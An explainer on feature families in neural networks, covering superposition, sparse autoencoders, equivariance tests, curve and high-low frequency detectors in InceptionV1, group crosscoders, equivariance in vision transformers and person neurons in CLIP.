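# Feature families in neural networks: what they are and the evidence for them

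## What a feature family is and what would count as evidence for one

A feature family is a set of features inside a neural network that are versions of one template and differ in the value of some variable. An image classifier may contain a group of curve detectors, each tuned to a different angle. A language model may contain one neuron for the word "die" in German text and another for "die" in Dutch. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a trained network's internals to work out how it turns inputs into outputs. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described feature families in 2023 as one of the biggest hopes for understanding large models. If features come in families, researchers can learn the template and the variable instead of studying each feature separately.

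### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, called its activation. It multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. Training sets the weights. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a separate set of activations for each token.

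A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Examples in Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* range from "this part of the image contains a curve" to "this text is Python code". This definition is loose, which matters for families. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions of it. They thought that counting any function of the input as a feature was too broad, because "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. Counting only properties that humans understand seemed too narrow, because a network might represent something real that nobody has a concept for yet. They tentatively used a third version, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. That definition leaves open whether "the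 token 'die' in German" is a feature in its own right or a mixture of "die" and "German", and much of the evidence about language models depends on the answer.

A layer's activations give the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. Elhage and colleagues work from the hypothesis that each feature has a direction in this space. If two features with directions W₁ and W₂ are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the layer's activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. A feature with a neuron to itself is a special case, in which the direction runs along that neuron's axis. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

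Many neurons do not line up with a single feature. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both "poetry" and "dice". It also cites a finding that GPT-4 could write a short explanation capturing more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of the about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

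One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with three features in two dimensions, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength t, reading the activations along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero recovers the features' strengths exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, their vectors cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as if no feature were active. Superposition therefore suits features that are seldom active together. Members of a family often meet this condition, since an edge has one angle and a token usually appears in text of one language. The number of nearly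 perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a high-dimensional space can hold a very large number of features with little overlap.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular feature directions 45 degrees away from the axes of two neurons makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions remain perpendicular.

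Researchers look for features in superposition with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small second network that they train on the activations of the first. In the notation of O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, it computes

h = σ(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d h + b_d,

where x is the list of activations, h is a longer list in which almost every entry is zero, σ is a nonlinear function and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training brings x̂ close to x while holding down the number of nonzero entries in h. Each entry of h is a latent, and the matching column of W_d is its direction. One of their SAEs rewrote vectors of 1,536 numbers using 3,072 latents, of which 16 were active at a time. A latent is a candidate feature. The training objective rewards good reconstruction from few pieces, and whether the model itself uses those pieces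 is a separate matter.

Much of the work on language models moved from neurons to SAEs because of problems with polysemantic neurons, but the move may have gone too far. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the layers that process each token's activations separately) are as sparse a basis for features as SAE latents are. So evidence from single neurons, which includes most of the early evidence for families, is still useful.

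### Olah's proposal

The definition of a feature family comes from an informal essay, *Interpretability Dreams*, in which Olah (2023) wrote that features "often appear to form families of analogous features, parameterized by some variable". The simplest variables are orientation, scale and hue. Olah thought more abstract variables were possible too, and could easily imagine language models having families of features for prominent people or for emotions.

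Researchers look for feature families because large language models have so many features to understand. These models have millions of neurons and, because of superposition, probably many more features than that. Olah compared this to a large database, whose structure can make it understandable despite its many entries, since someone who knows what the columns mean can read any row.

A layer with n features that can each be on or off has 2ⁿ possible states, far too many to study, so researchers look for the n features instead. If n runs into the millions, there are too many features to study one by one, and the features themselves need to be organised. Families are the simplest organisation of features that Olah could think of. In the best case, describing a family that covers 1,000 tokens in 50 languages would take one template and 1,050 parameter values instead of 50,000 separate investigations.

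Olah also considered having other AI systems do the labelling. He thought there was a significant chance that this would be very important, but he was uneasy about relying on one model to audit the safety of another.

Olah warned at the start of the essay that everything in it was "extremely speculative and uncertain". Most of the examples came from vision, mainly from the image classifier InceptionV1, because superposition had made comparable structure much harder to find in language models. In the accompanying overview, he described many of the possibilities as preliminarily demonstrated in InceptionV1 and the rest as open to researchers only if they can resolve superposition. The essay's one piece of direct evidence from language models was neurons for "token X in language Y", which "might be seen as a simple feature family". From this, Olah concluded that the idea that language models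 contain such families "seems likely to be true, at least in some cases".

That sentence claims that feature families exist. A few lines later the essay calls this kind of organisation "very widespread", which is a claim about frequency. The database comparison holds only if a person who knows the template can predict the members. Some of these claims can be true without the others. A model might contain a handful of perfect families while nearly all of its features belong to none, or it might be full of loose groups whose members nobody could predict from one another. Finding a good family in a language model is evidence only for existence, the least demanding of the three claims.

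### Category, parameterised family, equivariant family

The word "family" also covers claims of different strength about a single group of features.

In the weakest sense, a feature family is a category of features that concern similar subjects. For example, a model with features for several politicians has a category of politician features. A researcher who has found some of them knows to look for more, but cannot predict what the next one will respond to besides the politician's name, or how it will affect the model's output.

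In a parameterised family, the template and the parameter value together predict both when a member responds and what effect it has. Nanda's glossary entry gives roughly this criterion, describing families of distinct but analogous neurons or features, where understanding one should carry over to the others. The member with parameter value θ has response T(x, θ) to an input x, where T is the same function for every member. T has to be simpler than a list of the members. Otherwise any collection of features would qualify, since one could number them and define T as a lookup table.

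An equivariant family meets a stricter condition, which concerns what happens when the input changes. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, take the definition from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. A function f is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g in some set. Here x is the input and f is the part of the network that turns it into activations. On the left, g transforms the input before the network runs. On the right, the network runs first and g rearranges the activations.

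Suppose a strip of five pixels has a dark spot on the third, and a layer has one spot detector for each pixel. The activations are (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Here g is a shift of one place to the right. Shifting the strip puts the spot on the fourth pixel, so the activity moves to the next detector and the activations become (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Leaving the strip alone and shifting the list of activations gives the same result. A single detector that fired for a spot anywhere on the strip would instead be invariant: f(g·x) = f(x).

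Convolutional networks, the standard design for images when that article appeared, have this property for position because their designers copy the same weights to every place in the image. Olah and colleagues reported that training also produces it, approximately, for variables that nobody built in, such as the angle of a curve. They used the term broadly, including some families with missing members and others whose changes do not form a group in the mathematical sense, such as the change from a human to a dog version of a feature.

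The condition applies to directions as well as neurons. In the synthetic data of *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an input x is a sum of feature directions vᵢ with strengths αᵢ, and a matrix M transforms it. M acts on each term separately, so Mx = Σ αᵢ(Mvᵢ). This changes the directions but not the strengths. If Mvᵢ is the direction of another feature, the two features behave like neighbouring detectors on the strip.

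Some authors instead use "feature family" to mean a hierarchy. O'Neill and colleagues use it for a broad "parent" latent and the narrower "child" latents that tend to fire along with it. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and Jiao, 2026) uses the word for a parent concept such as fruit and its children, apple, banana and pear. The children in such a hierarchy don't have to share a template, and the members of a parameterised family don't ever have to fire together.

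### Five tests on a grid of tokens and languages

The words "die", "was" and "in" exist in English, German and Dutch. A language model with a complete family of token-in-language features would have nine features for them, one for each cell of this hypothetical grid. Each cell gives the word's usual meaning in that language.

| Token | In English text | In German text | In Dutch text |
|---|---|---|---|
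| "die" | lose one's life | the | that, who |
| "was" | past tense of "be" | what | past tense of "be" |
| "in" | in | in | in |

The simplest test is whether the model has a feature for each cell of the grid. The evidence is much stronger if researchers choose the tokens and languages in advance and then find all nine features than if they browse through a model, notice three features that fit and draw a grid around them. One missing feature doesn't rule out a family, since even the vision families have some missing, but researchers should report the share of cells that are filled.

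If the grid is empty, the model might still represent language with a factored code, which has three features for the tokens and three for the languages, with one of each active at a time. Using a separate feature for each of the nine token-language pairs is a conjunctive code. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes the same contrast for coloured shapes, where a network can have a neuron for every pair of shape and colour, or separate neurons for shapes and for colours.

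The conjunctive code needs more features, but the next layer can compute more from it. A neuron in that layer can add up its inputs and fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for white circles or black triangles. No weighted sum can do this with separate colour and shape neurons. The weights for "black" and "circle" would have to add up to more than the neuron's threshold, and so would those for "white" and "triangle", while "black" with "triangle" and "white" with "circle" stayed below it. This is impossible because both pairs of sums add up to the same four weights, which can't total both more and less than twice the threshold. The word "die" poses a similar problem. Adding an effect of "die" to an effect of German is unlikely to predict what should follow the word in German, so a model may benefit from a separate feature for the combination.

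The choice of code also limits what a probe can show. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations. In the conjunctive code, a probe for "red" succeeds because it can add up all the neurons for red shapes, but Olah notes that it would be odd to say the network has a "red" feature. Similarly, a probe for "German" could succeed whether the network has one German feature or thousands of token-in-German features.

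Each candidate feature for a cell should respond as its place in the grid predicts. For "was" in German, the informative inputs are the near misses, "was" in a Dutch sentence and "die" in a German one. A feature that fires for every "was" covers a whole row, and one that fires throughout German text covers a whole column. To test equivariance, one can keep the token, change the sentence around it from German to Dutch, and see whether the activity moves one cell along the row. Translating the sentence is a messier test because it usually replaces the token too. For example, "die Frau" becomes "the woman" in English, which moves the activity outside the grid.

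Besides responses, researchers can compare the features' weights and directions. Olah and colleagues write the condition on weights as W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)), where T maps each neuron to its counterpart elsewhere in the family. If T replaces German with Dutch, the neuron for "in" in German should connect to German features with the same weights as the neuron for "in" in Dutch connects to the corresponding Dutch features. This is most likely to hold in the row for "in", since the word does the same job in all three languages. In the row for "die", a template might perfectly predict when the features fire and still mispredict their effects, because the German article calls for a noun and the English verb does not.

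For directions, the natural pattern to look for is a constant offset, as in the "king" and "queen" example. The step from German to Dutch should be the same for every token, so the direction for "was" in Dutch should equal the one for "was" in German, plus "die" in Dutch, minus "die" in German. But if all nine directions were exact sums of a token direction and a language direction, we could not tell from the activations whether there were nine features or a factored code with six. A rough fit is therefore easier to reconcile with nine separate features than a perfect fit is.

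A further test is to intervene. Switching off the feature for "die" in German should damage the model's predictions after that word in German and leave Dutch alone. Replacing its activity with that of the Dutch member should push the predicted next word towards Dutch. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels:

- the activations carry some information about the feature;
- a given type of decoder can read it accurately;
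- its direction is correctly identified;
- a reconstruction can stand in for the original activations without changing the model's behaviour;
- intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway claimed;
- the account predicts the outcome of changes to which nobody fitted it.

We can use the grid to reach the last of these directly by fitting the template on eight cells, predicting the ninth cell's response, direction and effect, and comparing those predictions with measurements.

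These results all need a baseline because a grid can appear without a family in the model. Text already comes sorted by token and language, so a method that merely groups similar inputs will produce groups that resemble cells. A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents also offers many chances of a lucky match. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with key parts frozen at random values. According to figures that Shi and colleagues collect, controls of this kind scored 0.87 on how well a verbal description predicts when a latent fires, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. A latent with a convincing label such as "'was' in German" is therefore weak evidence by itself. The same search should do clearly worse on a dictionary with random directions, or on an untrained model. Shuffling is an easier check. Zhang and colleagues compare their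 fruit-like hierarchies with versions in which they randomise the siblings. One can similarly reassign the grid's features to languages at random and measure whether the offsets still line up.

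## Rotated, scaled and recoloured features in vision networks

The best-documented feature families are in InceptionV1, a 2014 network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Olah and colleagues found many transformed copies of the same features among its neurons. They also found at least some equivariance in every model they had studied that was trained on natural images.

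InceptionV1 is convolutional, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position and produces a map of where it fires. Researchers can therefore study one neuron for each feature, instead of tens of thousands of copies that differ only in position. The first five layers, which researchers call early vision, have 1,056 neurons, few enough for people to look at every one.

### Families in InceptionV1

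The families that Olah and colleagues describe vary in angle, size, colour and direction:

| Template | Parameter | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Curve detector | Angle | A full turn |
| Line detector | Angle | Half a turn, after which a line looks the same |
| Hatch-texture detector | Angle | A quarter turn |
| Circle detector | Size | Small circles in early layers, large ones in later layers |
| Colour centre-surround detector | Hue | One hue in the centre, the opposite hue around it |
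| Dog-snout detector | Direction | Left or right |

Some families have two parameters. A colour contrast detector fires when one hue is on one side and the opposite hue is on the other, so detectors in this family vary in both hue and angle. If a detector responds to red on the left and cyan on the right, shifting both hues by 180° on the colour wheel swaps the two colours, and so does rotating the detector by 180°. In general, (hue + 180°, angle) is the same detector as (hue, angle + 180°), so a full grid of hues and angles lists every detector twice.

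Olah and colleagues also include looser cases, such as dog-head detectors for short and long snouts, or human and dog versions of the same feature. They consider these essentially the same phenomenon, but the evidence for them is harder to check because no fixed operation, comparable to rotating a photograph by 30 degrees, turns a picture of a dog into the matching picture of a person.

### Ten curve detectors

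The main example is a set of ten neurons in the fifth layer that fire for curves, each most strongly at a different angle. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the ten are rotated versions of one feature by rotating images that made one neuron fire and recording the others. Each neuron's activation rose and fell in a bell shape around its own angle, and as one neuron stopped firing, another started.

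This is the equivariance condition, with a rotation as g and the activations of the ten neurons as f(x). If the detectors were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart. A curve that matched the third detector might give activations of (0, 0.3, 1, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Rotating the image by 36 degrees would give (0, 0, 0.3, 1, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The real detectors are unevenly spaced, so the condition holds only approximately.

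Photographs contain much besides curves, so the researchers also drew curves of known angle and radius. These drawings raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average. The neurons tolerated a wide range of radii, and colour made little difference. However, barely visible changes in angle or curvature sometimes moved an activation by several standard deviations. The template predicts a neuron's response well on a coarse scale but does not capture these fine variations.

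Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand for one of the ten neurons, without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came from images with curves at the right angle. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output, and some of the remaining images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The researchers expected these conclusions to carry over to the other nine neurons, but the strength of that inference depends on the evidence that all ten work alike.

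### Symmetry in the weights

Some of that evidence comes from the weights. They should satisfy the condition from the previous section,

W(a → b) ≈ W(T(a) → T(b)),

where T maps each neuron to its counterpart. In a convolutional network, W(a → b) is itself a small grid of numbers, because neuron b takes input from neuron a at several neighbouring positions. If T is a rotation, it has to turn this grid as well.

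High-low frequency detectors are a simple case, in which unrotated inputs produce rotated outputs. These neurons fire when one side of a patch has fine texture and the other side is smooth, as often happens where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), Schubert, Voss and colleagues found fifteen of them in the fourth layer. On artificial images, each responded to a limited range of angles, and together they covered the full circle.

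The network could have built these detectors in at least two ways. It could have combined neurons that already responded to texture boundaries at particular angles, or arranged the inputs from neurons with no preferred angle differently for each detector. To find out, the researchers looked at the strongest weights into each detector. For all the detectors, these came from the same two groups of neurons in the previous layer. One group seemed to respond to fine textures and the other to coarse ones.

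They then checked the grouping with a matrix factorisation, which approximates the weights using a few combinations of input neurons, each with its own spatial pattern. It recovered a high-frequency and a low-frequency combination. When they showed the network artificial textures, the response of both combinations varied with the texture's frequency but little with its angle.

The rotation is in the spatial patterns. Suppose K₀ is the grid of weights from the high-frequency group to a detector at angle zero. A detector at angle θ has approximately the grid

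K_θ(p) = K₀(R₋θ p),

where p is a position in the grid and R₋θ turns it back by θ. The weights from the low-frequency group are close to −K_θ, so each area that one group excites, the other inhibits. Two groups of inputs and one grid therefore describe most of the wiring of fifteen neurons.

Schubert and colleagues report exceptions, such as an input neuron that already detects contrasts between textures and has its own spatial structure, yet contributes as if it were a plain high-frequency detector. They also suspect that the two groups are unusually clear in InceptionV1 because its design passes the signal through a small number of neurons at this point. But they found the same family, built from the same two components, in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet. The detectors in those networks appeared between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers, close to their position in InceptionV1.

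Connections between two rotated families are more complicated, because both ends turn. Olah and colleagues show this with four early curve detectors and four later ones, each set spaced 90 degrees apart. An early detector excites the later detector for the same angle and inhibits the one for the opposite angle. What matters is the difference between the angles:

W(θ₁ → θ₂) ≈ w(θ₂ − θ₁),

with the weight grids turning along with the curves. Four inputs and four outputs have sixteen connections, but only four differences are possible (0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees), so four grids predict all sixteen. Hue families follow a similar rule. A colour detector excites the next layer's detector for the same hue, tends to inhibit those for slightly different hues and has almost no effect on those for very different ones.

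Symmetric weights are stronger evidence than neurons that look alike, because they imply equivariance on every image. Suppose that neuron b computes

b(x) = σ(Σₐ W(a → b) a(x)),

where the sum runs over the neurons of the previous layer and σ is the nonlinear function. Suppose also that the previous layer is equivariant, so that T(a) responds to the transformed image exactly as a responded to the original: T(a)(g·x) = a(x). If the weights are symmetric, then

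T(b)(g·x) = σ(Σₐ W(T(a) → T(b)) T(a)(g·x)) = σ(Σₐ W(a → b) a(x)) = b(x).

So T(b) must respond to any transformed image just as b responds to the original, even if nobody has tested that image. The reverse does not follow, because two neurons can respond in matching ways to a set of test images while relying on different inputs. For example, one curve detector might depend on fur and another on the rims of cups. A person comparing pictures of what excites each neuron could easily miss this difference.

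The published examples satisfy the condition only approximately. Olah and colleagues chose them to be easy to read, picking the four pairs of curve detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, and the hue detectors for their simple connections. They give no average error for a whole family, so the typical error is unknown.

A more demanding test is to build the family from its description. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how InceptionV1 assembles its curve detectors, then wrote the weights of an artificial version by hand. The artificial neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of angles and radii, so for this family, at least, the researchers understood the template well enough to reproduce its members.

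### A network with sixteen enforced rotations

Some networks have rotation built in, just as convolutional networks have position built in. Their designers force the weights between two neurons to depend only on how the neurons are rotated relative to each other. Olah and colleagues also predicted that if the families in InceptionV1 are what they seem to be, such a network should learn the same templates.

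The researchers trained such a network on ImageNet, with a design loosely based on InceptionV1. Half of its neurons came in sets of 16 rotated copies, and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. In the fifth layer, they found counterparts of several large natural families: detectors for curves, boundaries, sharp curves that stick out, and fur parting in a particular direction.

The design guaranteed the 16 copies, so they are not evidence for feature families. Training did fill the sets with familiar templates, which is real but limited support. The researchers matched the features by eye and did not report how many families lacked a counterpart. Curve detectors are also so common in vision networks that they could have been predicted without assuming families exist. The fur detectors are a more specific match, though both networks learned from the same photographs.

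The researchers blamed the network's "abysmal" test accuracy on having made no effort to tune it. Later work supports this explanation by showing that enforcing symmetry doesn't have to make a network worse. *Quick ViTs* (2025) builds quarter turns and reflections into vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. One of these models matched the standard version on classification and segmentation (marking out the regions of an image) with 61% of the computation. Enforcing symmetry also means researchers don't have to find the families afterwards.

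### Missing members and inexact copies

Olah and colleagues had to search extensively through individual neurons to find the families in an ordinary network. They warned that the copies may be inexact, because one neuron may have slightly different wiring or a small exception that others in its family lack. Someone who studied only the template would miss such differences.

Rotated families become less prominent in the middle layers, where mirrored pairs are common. This is perhaps because edges in photographs can occur at any angle, but dogs face left about as often as right and are seldom upside down. Olah and colleagues thought that the vast majority of features in early vision varied by rotation, hue, scale or some combination of these. This is the strongest claim anyone has made about how common families are in a part of a network, but their article gives no count to support it.

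The ten curve detectors leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of angles. Cammarata and colleagues pointed out that other neurons, called "double curve" detectors, partly fill these gaps. Because each responds to curves at two very different angles, they look like a case of superposition, with two members of the family sharing one neuron.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, tested this with sparse autoencoders. For the fifth layer, Gorton trained one on the group of neurons where curve detectors are concentrated, using eight times as many latents as neurons. Gorton then repeated the experiment with drawn curves. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at angles that no known neuron detected, filling several of the gaps.

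One double curve neuron split mainly into three latents, one for each of its two angles and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active latents. As the penalty rose, the latent for both angles weakened and the two single-angle latents strengthened, as one would expect if the neuron combined two features.

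So a family can look incomplete because researchers searched for its members among single neurons. Gorton called the work a very early report and gave examples without a systematic count. The work also doesn't establish how many curve detectors there are. Gorton has pointed to evidence that they lie along a continuous curve in activation space. If they do, the number of members may partly depend on how finely the autoencoder divides that curve.

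### Group crosscoders

An ordinary SAE finds possible members of a family but doesn't show which of them belong together. Gorton automated this grouping for the fifth layer of InceptionV1 in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024). A group crosscoder is an SAE that receives the activations for one image and predicts the activations for every transformed version of it. Gorton used 32 versions: 16 rotations and their mirror images. The equations are the same as an ordinary SAE's, except that the output x̂ approximates 32 lists of activations placed end to end. Gorton follows the same point of the image as the image turns.

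Each latent therefore has a direction made up of 32 blocks, one for each version of the image. Neighbouring rotations are 22.5 degrees apart. If two latents detect the same curve at angles 90 degrees apart, shifting the blocks of one by four places should reproduce the other. Gorton defined the similarity of latents i and j as the best match over all such rearrangements,

S_ij = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g(dⱼ)),

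where dᵢ is the full direction of latent i and cos measures how closely two directions align. Two perfect members of one family score 1.

The blocks also show a feature's symmetry, without anyone having to decide in advance which kind of feature it is. They match again only after a full turn for a curve detector, but after half a turn for a line detector.

Gorton plotted the latents in two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep similar items close together. The latents formed distinct clusters that largely matched the families researchers had earlier assembled by hand. Some clusters were also ordered internally, such as one that ran from sharp corners to gentler bends. A map of latents from an ordinary SAE showed structure within families, for example among the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were much less clear.

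The crosscoder had two advantages in this comparison, and their effects are hard to separate. It was trained on transformed images, and its map used a similarity score that ignores differences in rotation and reflection. The ordinary SAE's map used plain cosine similarity, which can place a horizontal and a vertical line detector far apart even if they share a template. A fairer test would also give the ordinary SAE a score that allows for rotation. Gorton had earlier tried a similar approach, comparing how ordinary latents respond to each transformed image, but left out the results. Gorton also judged the clusters by eye and did not measure how well they matched the hand-made families. The crosscoder is a convenient way to find candidate families, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from its training.

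### How much equivariance networks learn

Inspecting features one at a time cannot show how much of a network is equivariant. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, measured this automatically. Their score for neuron c under a rotation g is

E(c, g) = max over c′ of corr(f(g·x)_c, g·f(x)_c′).

The researchers rotate the image and record the map of neuron c. They then run the original image, rotate the maps of all the neurons in the layer and find the one that correlates best with the recorded map. If the best match is c itself, the neuron is invariant, and if it is another neuron, the two behave like members of a rotated family. The gap between equivariance and plain invariance is a rough measure of how much a layer relies on families.

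In a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, rotation equivariance was much higher than invariance in the early and middle layers. Equivariance then fell with depth, as Olah and colleagues saw in InceptionV1. Every layer had 20 neurons, so the fall can't be due to later layers having fewer neurons that could be rotated copies of one another. Randomly rotating the digits by quarter turns during training made no visible difference until the late layers. Early layers apparently learn rotated copies even when training doesn't specifically encourage it.

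Bruintjes and colleagues also looked for what increases equivariance, mostly by shifting images instead of rotating them. Training on randomly cropped images increased it from the middle layers onwards, as did RandAugment, which makes random edits to images. Horizontal flips had no clear effect. Wider networks were less equivariant than narrow ones, even though having more neurons makes a chance match more likely. The researchers take this as a sign that equivariant features arise from a need to compress. In the cropping and RandAugment experiments, however, equivariance and invariance were equal, so the increases came from neurons that ignore position and involved no new families.

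Among six large pretrained models, the four convolutional networks had more rotation equivariance in their intermediate layers than a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which also processes images in patches. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) seems to conflict with this result. It tested 410 image classifiers and found that larger and more accurate models were generally more equivariant, and that convolutional networks had no significant advantage over other models of equal accuracy.

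The two teams measured different things. Gruver and colleagues transform an image very slightly and calculate how fast the model's output departs from perfect equivariance. A classifier's output should stay the same, so for classifiers this tests invariance at the end of the network. Bruintjes and colleagues compare single neurons inside the network, and only for rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. In their results, the vision transformer scored low in the intermediate layers but had the highest rotation equivariance of the six models after its final pooling step, which averages over positions. A stable final output is therefore poor evidence of feature families in the intermediate layers.

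### Vision transformers

Vision transformers have replaced networks like InceptionV1 in much of computer vision, and their internal features change when an image is rotated. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares whole-image features from five models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, before and after rotation. The similarity between the two sets of features fell as the angle grew, most steeply in DINOv2. This drop does not show whether activity passes in an orderly way between family members or changes without any pattern.

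In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic tested whether activations change in an orderly way when an image is rotated by 90 degrees. They fitted a single matrix M to predict the change. The table gives the share of variance explained by M and by assuming that the activations stay the same.

| Model | Images | With M | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Drawn shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 |
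| Vision transformer | Drawn shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 |
| ZooBot (convolutional) | Galaxies | 0.942 | 0.908 |
| DinoBloom (transformer) | Blood cells | 0.883 | 0.777 |

The small convolutional network changed a great deal under rotation, and M captured nearly all of the change. The transformer trained on ordinary photographs changed little. M explained about three fifths of the error left by assuming no change in that transformer, and about half in the blood-cell model.

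An orderly change is not enough to establish a feature family. In a family of single neurons, M would move each neuron's activity to one counterpart, but a general matrix can mix all the neurons together. Olah and colleagues had already noted that a network can be equivariant without containing transformed copies of neurons.

Erdogan and Lucic used the matrix M to build an SAE that stores each feature once and uses the matrix to rotate it. An ordinary SAE needs a separate latent for each rotated version, and a group crosscoder needs a separate block. On the drawn shapes, classifiers using the new SAE's output identified shapes, positions and orientations more accurately than those using ordinary SAEs or group crosscoders. The new SAE often reconstructed the activations less well, notably in the vision transformer. Separating the template from the parameter can make features more useful, but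 the symmetry is built into this SAE, so its results can't show that the model organises its own features that way.

More direct evidence comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). The researchers trained SAEs on every layer of three vision transformers and labelled 6,600 latents by hand. In the second layer of one model, they found latents that each responded to curves at a particular angle and together covered all angles, much like the curve neurons in InceptionV1. They also found latents for particular rows, columns and patches, which together covered the whole image. Transformers have to learn to use position as a parameter because they lack convolution's built-in sliding grid of weights.

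The researchers then traced the inputs of a latent for upward-bulging curves. Colour contrasts fed into a line detector, line detectors fed into a curve detector, and curves and lines together fed into the final latent. InceptionV1 builds its curves through similar stages. This suggests that curve families don't depend on convolution and can appear in SAE latents as well as single neurons. But the published circuit covers only one angle, and nobody has yet shown that the other curve latents have rotated versions of the same connections. Finding such connections in InceptionV1 made the evidence for its curve family so strong.

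## Person, region and emotion neurons in CLIP and later multimodal models

Angle, size and hue are easy to measure, which helped researchers test the vision families closely. People, places and emotions cannot be measured on a similar scale, but they are closer to the families that Olah imagined in language models. The first large collection of candidate families came from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 to match images with captions.

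CLIP has two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for a caption. Training takes images and captions from the internet, raises the score of each image with its own caption and lowers its score with the captions of other images. Leaving out some details of the final layers, the score is

score = (x_imgᵀ W x_text) / (‖x_img‖ ‖x_text‖),

where x_img holds the activations of neurons near the end of the image encoder, x_text is the text encoder's output and W is a matrix of weights. Captions often name a politician, a city or a mood, so the image encoder has to represent more than shapes and objects.

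### Neurons for photographs, drawings and written names

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to photographs, drawings and written names of the same thing. It called these multimodal neurons and compared them to human neurons that fire for photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and for her written name. One CLIP neuron responds to photographs, drawings and comics of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". A person detector in InceptionV1, by contrast, responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or to text.

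"Text" here means text inside a picture, since the image encoder receives only pixels. Later studies often use "multimodal" instead for features that fire both on an image and on a separate piece of text. *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons* (2017) had already described such features. In its model, 306 of the 512 neurons in the layer joining images and text were active for both, including neurons for Halle Berry, George Bush and Colin Powell.

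A multimodal neuron is roughly invariant to the medium, so the same neuron responds to a photograph of Spider-Man and to a drawing of him. If such neurons form a family, its parameter must be the subject. CLIP also has neurons for art styles, which respond to how a picture is drawn or photographed. Subject and medium therefore seem to be represented more by a factored code, with separate neurons for each, than by one neuron for each combination.

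Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models, mainly the mid-sized RN50-x4. For each neuron, they looked at artificial images optimised to excite it, the dataset images that excited it most, and the English words that excited it most when rendered as images. They classified a sample of 50 neurons and found 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic but responded to separate things that each made sense, and 6% remained unexplained.

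The researchers then sorted a selection of neurons into families by hand. These included families for people, regions, emotions, religions, brands, holidays, fictional universes, colours and time periods. The 76% figure does not measure how common families are, because a neuron can be easy to interpret without belonging to one.

### Person neurons

The neuron for Donald Trump is the best-studied member of the person family. Researchers hand-labelled about 650 images that excited it to different degrees. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, including caricatures, effigies and political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. The neuron fired more weakly for close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

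One possible template for the family is that the neuron for person P responds to anything in proportion to how strongly it is associated with P. Goh and colleagues noticed that the Trump neuron's response to other people followed their informal sense of who is associated with whom. But to make the template useful, someone would need to measure association independently, for example by counting how often names occur together, and check the predictions on several neurons. Otherwise, readers have to rely almost entirely on their own knowledge of each person to predict what a neuron will respond to.

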